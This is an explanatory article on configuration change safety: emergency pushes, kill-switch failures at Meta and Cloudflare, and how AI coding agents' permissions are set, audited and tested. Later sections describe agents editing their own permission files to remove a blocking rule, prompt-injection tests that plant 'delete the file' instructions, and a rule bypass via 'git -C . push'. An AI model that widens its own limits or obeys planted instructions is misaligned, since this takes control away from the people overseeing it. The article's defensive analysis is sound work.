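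The delay came from the way MobileConfig saves time and data in normal use. An app checks for new config when the user opens it, unless it has checked within the past four hours. It also keeps using the old value of any setting it has already read until it restarts, and a phone can leave an app paused in the background for days.

MobileConfig now has a feature called emergency push, which works in four steps:

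1. Every config has an emergency version number. When a developer starts an emergency push, the number goes up by one.
2. The developer chooses which phones to notify, for instance by model, app version, country or language.
3. The server sends those phones the name of the config and its new number.
4. Each phone compares that number with its own. If the new one is higher, the phone asks the server for the latest values and for an action to take.

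The mildest action is to do nothing, so the new values take effect when the app next restarts. The app can also use the new value the next time it reads the setting, restart when the user switches to another app, or restart immediately, even if someone is using it.

The version number lets phones that were off or had no connection catch up on a missed push. When the app next opens and fetches its config, the phone detects the missed push and takes the action. If an old notification arrives late, its number is no higher than the phone's own, so the phone can ignore it.

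Guo and colleagues measured how quickly a changed setting spread, as the share of all reads that returned the new value.

| Time after the change | No emergency push | Push without a restart | Push with an immediate restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 26% | 40% | near 100% (inferred) |
| 24 hours | 85% | 92% | near 100% (inferred) |

The push alone helped surprisingly little. After four hours, 60% of reads still returned the old value, because phones had received the new one but their apps were not yet using it. The test used a setting that the app reads as soon as it opens, which is the hardest kind to update, so others would probably have spread faster. Guo and colleagues inferred the figure in the last column from the design rather than measuring it, because they weren't willing to restart the app on real users' phones for an experiment. They confirmed on their own phones that the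 app restarts within seconds.

Meta uses an emergency push to fix config errors about once a quarter, nearly always with a restart. By comparison, its developers make more than 2,700 ordinary value changes on an average workday, or about 175,000 a quarter.

The emergency path also lets Meta tolerate older config in normal use. An app whose config is more than, say, 48 hours old could wait to start until it has fetched a new copy. Meta leaves this limit off by default, partly because emergency push can remove a harmful value quickly. Meta therefore depends on emergency push working when it's needed.

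### When the off switch fails

In 2021 it didn't work. Meta also uses emergency push to turn off less important features when its data centres are short of capacity, and practises this in large drills.

Years earlier, engineers had noticed that damaged storage on some phones made many configs look wrong at once. Until then, an emergency push had only ever corrected a single setting, so they added a rule that if a phone's storage held too many emergency-pushed configs, the app should treat the storage as damaged and return every setting to its default. The rule worked well for years. Then the drills grew, and one of them turned off enough features to cross the limit. Many healthy phones discarded all their current settings, including thousands unrelated to the drill. A real capacity shortage would have triggered the same reset while the data centres were already overloaded.

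Cloudflare's off switch failed on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the November outage. The company was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off through the global config system, which reaches every server within seconds and had no staged rollout.

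The tool consisted of test rules that another rule started. The "killswitch" correctly skipped the starting rule, but a bug that was many years old made later code look for that rule's results and crash when it found none. Cloudflare (2025) reports that customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic got errors for about 25 minutes.

The engineers had followed the standard procedure, and the killswitch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule of this type. The shop could have the same problem if it switched off a slow fraud checker and the refund code crashed because the fraud score was missing.

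Cloudflare had sent the important change through the careful path and the trivial one through the fast path, probably because it looked trivial. Its first list of repairs after the November outage had included "more global kill switches".

Off switches are still worth having. Google's engineers ended the Service Control crashes with a "red button" that they had built along with the new quota check. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready to roll out after about 25 and finished the rollout within 40. Without it, they would have had to stop the crashes another way, perhaps by repairing the policy data or releasing new code. But turning something off is also a config change, and it can put a program into a state that nobody has tested. It is safest to discover this in a drill, which needs to include the switches people haven't used before.

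### Standard, normal and emergency changes

IT service management, the practice of running an organisation's computer systems as a service to its users, has long had names for these paths. ITIL, a widely used guide to the field, sorts changes into three classes by how they get approved. The examples here come from the shop.

| Class | Approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Somebody approves the type of change once, in advance, because it is low-risk and well understood | A script lowers the refund ceiling during a wave of fraud |
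| Normal | Somebody assesses and approves each change before it goes live | Raising the refund ceiling from $50 to $75 |
| Emergency | A few people assess and approve it quickly, because waiting would do more harm | Stopping all refunds while someone is exploiting the agent |

Under this scheme, CrowdStrike was in effect treating its July update as a standard change. It said it sent the update out because it had stress-tested that type of update in March, trusted the validator, and had sent out earlier updates successfully. Those would be good reasons to pre-approve a type of change if every new change were like the old ones, but this update was the first to use the 21st field. Cloudflare's killswitch had the same weakness, since the written procedure covered switching off a rule but everyone's experience was with other kinds of rule.

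So a company should define a standard change narrowly enough for a program to check. The shop's pre-approved change could be "lower `max_refund_usd` to no less than $10 and change nothing else", and anything outside those limits would be a normal change. After the outage, CrowdStrike similarly changed its validator to accept only a wildcard in the 21st field.

The three classes concern approval, which takes people's time. A canary takes mostly machine time, so pre-approval is no reason to skip it. A standard change can still run on a few servers for ten minutes without anyone having to watch it.

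### How to build an emergency path on purpose

If someone talked the shop's agent into paying out ten $50 refunds a minute, the shop would lose $500 a minute. Delaying the fix two minutes so a second person could read it would cost $1,000. A ten-minute canary would cost $5,000, and MobileConfig's usual four and a half hours of canaries would cost $135,000.

The shop should obviously skip the long canary. It has much less reason to skip the other checks:

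- The schema check takes milliseconds, and a value of the wrong type could stop the payment service for honest customers too.
- The log should record who made the change, when and why, because the people who join the repair an hour later will need to know what has already changed.
- A second person can read a one-line change over the phone. Two minutes is a lot at $500 a minute, but an engineer in a hurry is more likely than usual to mistype a value or edit the wrong file. If nobody else is awake, the shop could let one person go ahead and have a colleague read the change in the morning.

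Validators are a harder case. An engineer who wants to stop the refunds might set the ceiling to $0, but the shop's validator would reject that because it requires at least $1. Setting `issue_refund` to "deny" would work, but the engineer would have to figure that out during the emergency. The shop could write down the right edit in advance, or let people on the emergency path override a validator and record the override.

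A very short trial is often still possible. In December, Cloudflare's automated alerts fired three minutes after the killswitch change went out. If Cloudflare had sent the change to a small part of the network first and waited five minutes, similar alerts might have stopped it there, though an unneeded testing tool would have stayed on for five more minutes. A trial this short catches only obvious failures. Google's monitoring took 17 minutes to raise an alert about the Gemini safety filter, because only some specific requests triggered the problem.

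Cloudflare's "break glass" procedure lets certain people temporarily get extra permissions during a severe incident. In both of its 2025 outages, security systems blocked engineers from tools they needed. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered only some of the tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people. Giving more people emergency access makes it more likely that the right person is available, but also that somebody uses it carelessly, so logging its use becomes more important.

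The emergency path also can't depend on the system it's meant to repair. In November, Cloudflare's customers had to pass Turnstile, its own bot check, to log in to the dashboard. Turnstile was down, so customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings to get around the outage. Google's first public notice of the June outage came about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes such notices. A shop has the same problem if its staff can reach the config only through its own website.

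Someone has to review an emergency fix afterwards, because a change that skipped its canary is still untested, even if it worked. One way to make sure this happens is to give the fix an expiry date. If nobody has put the shop's "deny" through the normal path after two days, for example, a named person should get a reminder. The setting itself should stay as it is, because an automatic return to "allow" would be dangerous if the hole were still open.

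Reviewers should also ask whether the change needed the emergency path. If engineers use that path every week, they may have frequent emergencies, but it's more likely that the normal path is too slow and they are bypassing it.

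## How are AI agents' tools and permissions set and changed today?

In the products below, one person can usually expand an AI agent's permissions in seconds or minutes, and the product doesn't require a colleague's review or a trial on a small group first. Whether anyone can later find out who made the change depends on where the setting is stored.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Agents that run on Amazon's cloud get their permissions differently.

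### Claude Code's rules

Claude Code sorts its rules into "allow", "ask" and "deny", much like the shop's config. A programmer's settings file might contain these:

```
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
  "deny":  ["Read(./.env)"]
}
```

Bash is the tool that runs typed commands. Under these rules, the agent may run the project's tests without asking, must ask before it sends commits to the shared repository, and may not read the file `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, no matter how specific it is. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies every `aws` command blocks `aws s3 ls` even if another rule allows that exact command.

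The program, not the model, enforces these rules. An instruction such as "never push" affects what the agent tries to do, but only a rule can block the attempt. Because the rules match the text of a command, a rule about `git push` misses the same action written as `git -C . push`. For limits that have to hold, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach.

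A developer can put rules in three places:

- a user file, which covers all of that person's projects
- a shared project file, which the team commits to git and which covers everyone working on the project
- a local project file, which covers one person in one project and which Claude Code keeps out of git

Only the shared file is managed like code. Git keeps its history, and a project that requires code review will normally require it for this file too. Anthropic's software combines the lists from all three files, so developers can add their own allow rules but can't remove the team's deny rules.

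People often add to the local settings file without opening it. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for every later session in that repository. This widens the agent's permissions with one keystroke in the middle of other work, and git doesn't record the change.

Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Perhaps most of the requests deserve approval, but the rate would be similar if users had stopped reading the prompts.

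A project's files can come from a stranger, so Claude Code ignores any project setting that would turn off all permission prompts. It also doesn't apply allow rules in the project's shared settings file until the developer says they trust the folder.

### Rules for a whole company

A company on Anthropic's Team or Enterprise plan can set rules for all its developers in a web console, and these override the developers' own. Only Owners and Primary Owners can edit the company's rules. The console checks each edit against a schema, but if it finds a problem, it only relabels the save button "Update with errors" and still lets them save. Anthropic explains that the schema can lag behind the newest version of the program, so a warning may be wrong.

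Claude Code checks the settings again when it loads them. If it can't read a value that locks something down, it uses the strictest value. If it can't read the list of deny rules, it also withholds the allow rules written beside them. A typo in these settings therefore tends to leave the agent able to do less, which is a good way for permission settings to fail. (A few settings fail the other way. Claude Code drops an unreadable minimum version number, for example.)

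New settings reach a developer's computer when Claude Code next starts, or within an hour if it's already running. That is fine for routine changes but slow in an emergency. If the shop's support agent got its settings this way, an hour's delay during the refund fraud would cost $30,000 at $500 a minute.

Anthropic keeps an audit log of who changed the settings, with references to the old and new values, but doesn't require a second person to approve changes. It advises administrators to test a change on one machine before rolling it out. On Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic, administrators can give each group of developers its own settings, so they could apply a change to one group first and monitor it themselves.

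Central settings also depend on the developer's computer to enforce them. Anthropic calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because developers can bypass them without administrator rights if their company doesn't manage the computer.

### Codex's sandbox and approvals

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the agent is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a developer's computer can write only to the current project and temporary folders, and has no network access. Developers keep their settings in a file in their home folder. A project's own settings file can override some of them, but Codex loads that file only if the developer trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

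Company administrators can set requirements for Codex, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which users can change only until Codex next starts. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, command rules in the requirements can be set to "prompt" or "forbidden" but not "allow", so they can only restrict what the agent may do. Other fields can give it more freedom. For example, adding "danger-full-access" to the list of permitted sandbox modes lets users turn the sandbox off.

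OpenAI's documentation says a saved change applies immediately to the users it covers. But Codex starts with its stored copy of the requirements if that copy hasn't expired, so some computers presumably get the change later. If Codex has no valid copy and can't reach OpenAI's servers, it runs without the centrally stored requirements. By default, Claude Code also runs without its company's settings if it has never fetched them and can't do so at startup, but an administrator can make it refuse to start instead. A Facebook server that loses its connection, by contrast, keeps using its old config.

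Codex administrators can give different groups different requirements, which would let them try a change on ten people first. But Codex applies only the first group policy that matches a user and doesn't add missing settings from the next one. If the trial group's policy contained only the line being tested, its ten members would lose every other limit in the normal group's policy.

A newer Codex feature, still in beta, lets administrators define named permission profiles and list the ones people may use. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex denies any profile not on the list, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions, so a software update can't give users a looser profile unless an administrator lists it.

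OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox. Its network policy blocks some destinations and requires approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar ones. OpenAI recommends that companies that distribute settings through device-management software keep those settings "under change control". Each company decides how much history and review that involves.

### Roles on Amazon's cloud

An agent on Amazon Web Services (AWS) acts under a role, which is an identity with attached policies that list what the agent may do. Anyone with permission to edit those policies can change the agent's permissions.

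AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* warns that agent roles accumulate permissions over time. It advises companies to alert the security team as soon as somebody changes a policy, and to keep a long-term log of what each agent does. An analysis tool compares the permissions a role has with the ones it has used, and people then decide which to remove, because an unused permission may still be needed. For instance, a shop's agent might have permission to refund gift cards but use it only in January. AWS recommends more frequent reviews for agents that can change production data than for agents that only look things up.

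These measures all start after the change is live. They can detect a permission that nobody should have granted, but the agent may have already used it. Companies that want a staged rollout or an approval step before the change have to add one themselves.

| Setting | Who may change it | History | Review before it takes effect | Staged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, user and local files | the developer | none built in | none | affects one person |
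| Claude Code, shared project file | anyone who can commit to the project | git | if the project requires it | none built in |
| Claude Code, central settings | the organisation's Owners | audit log | not required | by hand, by group on Enterprise plans |
| Codex, central requirements | administrators | up to the company | up to the company | by hand, by group |
| AWS, policies on an agent's role | anyone with rights to edit them | activity log | up to the company | up to the company |

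### When an agent can edit its own limits

Coding agents edit files, and their permissions are also stored in files, often inside the project they're working on. Some agents could therefore change their own permissions. An agent might remove a rule because it blocks a command needed for its task. A web page or document that the agent reads could also contain planted instructions to change its permissions. Claude Code applies most edits to its settings files without a restart, so such a change could take effect almost at once.

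Both companies guard against this. Claude Code never automatically approves a write to its settings folder, except in sessions where the user has made available the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic advises using that mode only on isolated machines. Codex's usual sandbox makes the Codex settings folder read-only unless someone overrides this. The sandbox is the stronger protection because it doesn't rely on a person who accepts nearly every prompt to notice a harmful one.

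A permission file needs an owner other than the agent. On one computer, that means storing the file where the agent's account can't write. A developer's agent normally runs under the developer's own account, so it can write wherever the developer can unless a sandbox or rule stops it. Files that an administrator installs in a system folder are therefore safer, as long as the developer doesn't also have administrator rights.

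In a shared repository, the file's owner is a person who must approve any change to it. The rule must also cover other agents. If the shop had a coding agent that could commit to its repository, that agent could change `issue_refund` from "ask" to "allow" for the support agent, even if the support agent couldn't edit the file.

### What 10,008 public repositories contain

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examines how people maintain agent config files in practice. The study covers 10,008 public GitHub repositories, which contained 6,145 of these files, mostly for Claude Code and some for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. For comparison, it also examines workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically, for example to test each new commit.

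| | Agent config files | GitHub Actions workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 6,145 | 24,436 |
| Median age | 4 months | 17 months |
| Never revised after the first commit | 58% | 14% |
| Median commits per month | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Declare permission limits | 0.5% | 33% |

Age explains part of the gap in revisions, since a four-month-old file has had less time to need a change. Madatha adjusts for this by dividing each file's commits by its age in months, and the gap shrinks but doesn't close. The adjustment probably overcorrects because it counts the commit that created the file, so a month-old file with no revisions scores 1.0, well above the typical workflow. A file without revisions isn't necessarily neglected, since it may work as written.

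The permissions figure is the most striking and the least reliable. It rests on only 31 files that declared limits, and the program that searched for them was fragile because agent products have no standard way of writing permissions. Madatha had to remove six false matches by hand. The program may also have missed some files, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the true share would be about 5%, still far below the 33% for workflows.

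A better reason for caution is that many permission settings never appear in a public repository. Claude Code keeps each developer's local rules out of git, and companies distribute central rules separately. Many of the files in the study are meant for instructions to the agent, so developers wouldn't put permissions there. An agent without declared limits is also still restricted by the product's own limits, such as Codex's lack of network access.

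The study's main finding is that 10.1% of 30,581 agent and workflow files are exact copies of a file in another repository, after adjusting for forks (copies of a whole project). Madatha presents this as evidence that agent configs spread by copying, but four-fifths of the files are workflows, so the figure doesn't show how many agent files are copies.

If 50 projects each paste in the same file and it turns out to allow too much, someone has to find and fix all 50 copies. Configerator's shared imports avoid this problem.

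### Two attempts at config-as-code for agents

Agyn and Rel(AI)Build both try to give agent settings the safeguards that code has. Agyn is a platform for running many agents inside a company. Benkovich and Valkov (2026) argue in *Agyn* that an agent's instructions, tools and access to secrets are decisions with real consequences, and that editing them in a vendor's web console hides them from code review. On Agyn, a team describes each agent in files for Terraform, a widely used tool that makes a computer system match a written description. The files go into git, colleagues review them, and a command applies the change.

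Agyn starts a separate copy of the agent for each conversation and shuts it down after five idle minutes by default. The next message starts a new copy from the latest definition, so changing the definition doesn't require restarting the platform. But a copy that's already running presumably keeps the definition it started with. If the shop tightened its refund rules because of a fraudster, the fraudster could stay on the old rules by never letting the conversation sit idle for five minutes.

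Benkovich and Valkov, who built Agyn, compare it with four other platforms in a table of seven features they chose, and only Agyn has all seven. They didn't measure whether teams using it make fewer mistakes or change their agents faster. Terraform lets a team review changes and see their history, but Benkovich and Valkov don't describe a staged rollout.

Madatha built Rel(AI)Build, which treats an agent's definition like a software package that people download and install. It works in four steps:

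1. A central registry stores each approved definition with its hash, which changes if anyone alters the text.
2. On installation, the tool computes the hash again and stops if it doesn't match.
3. Each definition belongs to one of five permission tiers, from "readonly" to "orchestrator". If a "readonly" agent lists a tool that runs commands, the tool reports an error and doesn't install it.
4. A lockfile records what the tool installed and where it came from.

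Rel(AI)Build can then translate one definition into the formats of seven coding products. The products differ in how strictly they enforce the definition, and Madatha says that several enforce little or nothing at this level. A tier checked at installation may therefore not limit what the agent does afterwards.

The lockfile has a stamp that reveals accidental edits, but any program running under the same user account can forge the stamp. Coding agents usually run under that account, so the lockfile has the same ownership problem as the permission files.

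Rel(AI)Build also measures how far a definition has drifted from the version a person last reviewed. It divides the number of distinct words the two versions share by the number of distinct words that appear in either, and it treats a score of 0.80 or more as low risk. Adding one new word to a definition with 100 distinct words gives a score of 100/101, or 0.99. The shop's one-word edit would score 1.0, because "ask" and "allow" both appear elsewhere in its config, so the set of words doesn't change. The edit would change the hash, but a harmless edit would change it too.

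Madatha tested whether the checks work as designed. All 237 definitions in the registry converted to the seven formats without errors. The tool also caught every violation planted for the test: 10 altered files, 15 agents with tools above their tier and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. Madatha notes that this only confirms that the detectors catch what they were written to catch. Madatha didn't measure whether the tool affected developers or the number of incidents.

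### A default that took a month to reverse

Careful review doesn't always catch a bad change to an agent, as Anthropic found in spring 2026. Users had complained for six weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which involved permissions.

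On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower quality and much shorter waits, so the company knew about the trade-off but misjudged what users wanted. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app couldn't change it. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

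The second change, made to the code on 26 March, was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it on every turn, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its actions. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of automated test, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from people trying to reproduce it.

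The third was a single line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of internal testing and released it on 16 April. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

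A drop that small is hard to detect. Distinguishing an agent that solves 60% of its test tasks from one that solves 57% takes more than 4,000 tasks per version, by the same rule of thumb as for the canary that measured clicks. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual ones.

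Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to see what each one does. It has also promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable, and wants more of its staff to use the public version.

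## How can a change to an agent's permissions be tested?

Anthropic's new tests measure whether Claude Code still does its job well after a change. The shop's edit of `issue_refund` from "ask" to "allow" raises a different problem, because the agent might do exactly the same job as before while nobody checks the payments. The shop needs to know which refunds the agent would pay that a person would have refused. It can start with methods that read only the settings, which take seconds and avoid the weeks and financial risk of a trial on live customers.

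### Comparing the declared permissions

An ordinary text comparison shows a reviewer that one word changed, but not that the word controls money. Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program, so that they can find every product that contains a faulty one. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, extend the idea to what an agent may do. Their file has typed fields for the agent's autonomy level, its tools and their side effects, the actions that need a person's approval, the reach of its passwords and keys, and what it logs. A program compares two versions of the file and names each kind of change. With invented field names, the shop's edit would look like this:

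```
tool:               issue_refund
side effect:        pays out money
approval required:  yes  ->  no
change type:        approval gate removed
```

The last line is the useful one because the shop's pipeline could use it to send every change of that type to a senior engineer, however short the edit, without needing any logic specific to refunds.

To test the comparison, Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format, including AutoGPT and Cline. They applied up to three random changes to each, such as adding a tool, switching off logging or removing an approval gate. The program found all 33 changes and labelled each one correctly. But the changes were synthetic, like Madatha's planted violations, and all of them were in fields that the program compares, so a miss would have meant a bug in the program.

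The comparison can't detect a power that nobody declared in the file. If the shop's payment key can also issue gift cards but the file mentions only refunds, the file won't change when an agent starts issuing gift cards. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. The shop could generate the file from its live config to keep the two consistent, but the comparison would still miss Python code that overrides the config.

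AgentRiskBOM also gives each agent a risk score, which rises when a high-risk tool has no approval gate. Dutta and Moharir compared this score with one from a second formula that uses different weights. The two scores ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but gave only six of the 13 (46%) the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated". The shop would do better to choose reviewers by the type of change than by a cut-off on the score.

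### When permissions run out

Comparing permissions one at a time works for "ask" and "allow", but not for permissions that an agent can use up. For example, if the agent may pay each customer one refund without approval, whether a call succeeds depends on the calls before it.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example in which widening a permission goes wrong in two ways at once. An agent's task is to delete object A once and object B once. It has two permissions, in this order:

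1. delete B, once
2. delete A, once

A monitor program checks each call by going down the list of permissions and using up the first one that fits. Somebody then widens the B permission to cover either object.

| Calls | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | both succeed | A uses up the widened permission, so B fails |
| B, then A | both succeed | both succeed |
| A, then A | the second fails | both succeed, each on a different permission |

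The agent can no longer do its task in the order A, B, and it can now delete A twice. Checking that the agent may delete A and may delete B would not reveal either problem, nor would a single successful run in the order B, A.

The shop could make the same mistake if it allowed one refund of the shipping cost and one refund of the goods per order, and somebody widened the shipping permission to cover either. An agent that refunded the goods first could then refund them again, but couldn't refund the shipping.

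A more sophisticated monitor wouldn't always help. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to delete A or B and the other to delete A or C. When the agent asks to delete A, the monitor has to use one of them before the next request arrives. If it uses the first, a later request to delete B fails, and if it uses the second, a later request to delete C fails.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues treat two properties separately. A change preserves workflows if every sequence of calls that worked before still works. It is safe if the forbidden sequences still fail. Adding a second "delete A" permission at the end of the list preserves every workflow but lets the agent delete A twice, so it isn't safe. Removing all the permissions would be safe but would break every workflow.

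Their system, Agenra, can certify that a change preserves workflows. It pairs the usage counters under the old permissions with those under the new ones, then checks that whenever the old permissions could cover a call, the new ones can too, and that the counters after the call still form a valid pair. If this is true for each call, it is true for sequences of any length. Raising a limit always passes, because each permission then has at least as many uses left as under the old permissions, and this stays true after every call. The researchers proved this reasoning in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

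The researchers tried the checks on 51 changes to permissions, 24 of which only reordered a list of four. A separate program explored every possible sequence to determine the right answers. The checks certified all 21 changes that preserved workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. The researchers wrote all 51 changes, so the result doesn't show how well the checks would work on changes that companies make. Two of the 21 certified changes broke the safety rules, which would surprise anyone who read the certificate as a general approval, but it means only that a change preserves workflows.

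They also certified one real change, in which the open-source app builder Dyad raised its free limit from five messages to ten. Even this required a simplified model, which leaves out how Dyad gives back the allowance when a message fails and resets it after a time.

A certificate can't settle whether the shop's edit is safe, because certificates assume that the approval rules stay the same and the edit removes one. Even a certificate that covered the edit would only confirm that the agent can still do everything it could do before, which is not in doubt.

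Agenra's other method, which is closer to what the shop needs, searches every sequence of calls up to a chosen length for one that breaks a stated rule. The researchers tried it on an agent that emails a report. When they removed the approval step, the search found a forbidden sequence, which they confirmed by running the real tools. The shop could state the rule "never refund an order that the agent hasn't looked up", and the search would find the case where the order database is off and refunds are still on.

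The search slows quickly as sequences get longer. With six tools, searching sequences of up to six events took under a second, and searching sequences of up to eight took 154 seconds. If the time kept growing at that rate, ten events would take about eight hours, and a long support conversation can easily include more than ten.

The proofs also leave several things to trust:

- The Python code that translates the rules and passes calls to the checker has to work correctly.
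- Each tool has to do only what its declaration lists. In one test, a tool deleted more than it had declared, and the monitor let the extra deletion through.
- Calls have to run one at a time.
- For the certificates, outside services have to return the same results under the old and new permissions.

Someone also has to think of the right rules. The researchers' first policy for the report agent didn't require the email's text to come from the step that removes private fields. When they replayed calls that agents had proposed in earlier trials, the policy allowed five that it should have blocked. The shop can write a rule about refund amounts and order numbers, but those fields aren't enough to check whether a customer's parcel was late.

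### Running the new rule on old requests

The shop has a record of who decided such cases. It can test a new rule by replay, which means taking past requests from the log and working out what the rule would have decided, without carrying anything out. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may execute, includes replay as a standard feature. It deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning, because a model may reason differently each time and a replay must always give the same answer.

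Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes an existing tool for testing changes to access rules for cloud resources. The tool fetches up to 90 days of access attempts and replays them under the current rules, then under the proposed ones. Comparing the two replays excludes differences caused by rule changes already made during the 90 days. The tool lists each attempt that would gain or lose access, and marks the result as unknown where it lacks information.

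The simulator covers only some resource types and fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries. The shop's agent gets 500 refund requests a day, so a similar tool with the same limit would fail on more than ten days of requests.

Suppose the shop writes its own replay and finds that the agent proposed 45,000 refunds in 90 days and people refused 900 of them. Under "allow", the agent would have paid all 900. If they averaged $30, that is $27,000, or $300 a day. Approvals take 500 minutes of staff time a day, which costs $200 at $24 an hour. On these figures, the edit would lose the shop $100 a day.

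The same log can be used to find a better edit. If 300 of the daily requests are for less than $20, and people refuse only 1.5 of those a day, for $12 each, then letting the agent pay only these without approval would cost $18 a day and save $120 of staff time. The shop's validator already limits unapproved refunds to $20, and replay can test whether that limit is a good one.

These sums are reliable only if the approvers' decisions were correct. If the approvers accept requests as readily as Claude Code's users accept prompts, the log contains bad refunds marked as good ones, and the replay underestimates the cost of "allow". Before relying on the replay, the shop could have someone recheck a few hundred approved refunds against the order records.

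### Log-only mode

Log-only mode does the same comparison on live requests. The system runs both rules and records what the new one would have decided, but enforces only the old one. This can help when past logs lack something the new rule needs, such as how many refunds a customer has had this year.

Amazon's policy service for agents checks each tool call as it passes through a gateway, and it has a log-only mode. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, every policy is either active or log-only. The service counts the requests for which a log-only policy would have changed the decision. If the count stays at zero, turning the policy on won't block any current traffic. Changing one field turns the policy on within seconds.

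The zero is reassuring for a narrowing change, where a new restriction might block legitimate work. For a widening change, it only means that nobody has yet asked for what the new rule would allow. The shop would expect a high count, and somebody would have to check the individual refunds behind it.

There are two traps for a shop that uses this service:

- Moving an active "forbid" rule to log-only stops enforcing it. If the planned change is to remove that rule, the "trial" is already the change.
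- The whole set of policies has a separate setting that is also called LOG_ONLY, and it overrides the individual ones. An engineer who wanted to try out one rule and changed this setting by mistake would turn off every rule in the set, including the refund ceiling.

Kubernetes lets administrators try out a rule that checks changes to its settings before they enforce it. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lists three actions for when a request breaks a rule. "Deny" rejects the request, "Warn" lets it through and tells the sender, and "Audit" lets it through and records the failure. A warning is a good intermediate step for human users because it gives them time to adjust. "Audit" is probably better for testing a rule on an agent, because the model might read a warning and change what it does next.

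### Why the log predicts imperfectly

An agent's next step depends on the outcome of its last one. Suppose the agent proposed a $50 refund, a person refused it, and the agent then offered a $10 voucher, which the customer accepted. Replaying the log under a rule that allows the refund would count both the refund and the voucher, for a total of $60. But an agent that had just paid $50 would have had no reason to offer the voucher. After the first decision that the new rule changes, the logged conversation no longer shows what would have happened. Log-only mode has the same weakness, because the agent still acts on the old rule's decisions.

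*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates the part of an agent's behaviour that replay can measure from the part it can't. The experiment gave five small language models ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file, and planted instructions in the text they read, such as one to delete the file. It then saved each model's next request and sent it unchanged to four permission systems, one with broad permissions and three that allowed only what the task needed.

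All four systems received the same 6,393 frozen requests, so their results can be compared exactly. Of these requests, 2,054 went beyond the task. The broad system carried out 1,649 of them, and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons. The three narrow systems carried out none of the 2,054.

After a refusal, each model got one more try. Hagverdiyev couldn't compare these tries in the same way because the refusal had changed what the model read. None of the second tries did any harm. Qwen3 always made a safe next move, while Mistral did so in only about 54% of cases, with unusable replies counted as failures. So a log of refusals under one model is a poor guide to how another model would react to them.

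*MasDrift* (2026), a test of how well groups of agents keep to their permissions, has the same problem in the other direction. Its evaluation automatically approves every confirmation request, then recalculates the results as if a person had refused them all. The recalculation can't include what an agent might have done after a refusal, so it probably makes refusals look more damaging than they would be.

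If refunds start to arrive immediately, more of the shop's customers will ask for them, and a few will ask for ones they don't deserve. If the agent's instructions still say that a person reviews every refund after that review has been removed, the agent may also keep proposing doubtful ones and expect somebody else to decide.

Running whole conversations again avoids part of this problem. The shop could set the agent to "allow", connect it to a fake payment service, and have another model play the customer. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn compares versions of its support agent by replaying anonymised past support cases.

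There is some evidence that such tests predict live results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the support agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. Versions of its card-delivery agent that failed fewer offline tests also got better satisfaction scores from real customers. But satisfaction scores don't measure whether an agent paid the right people.

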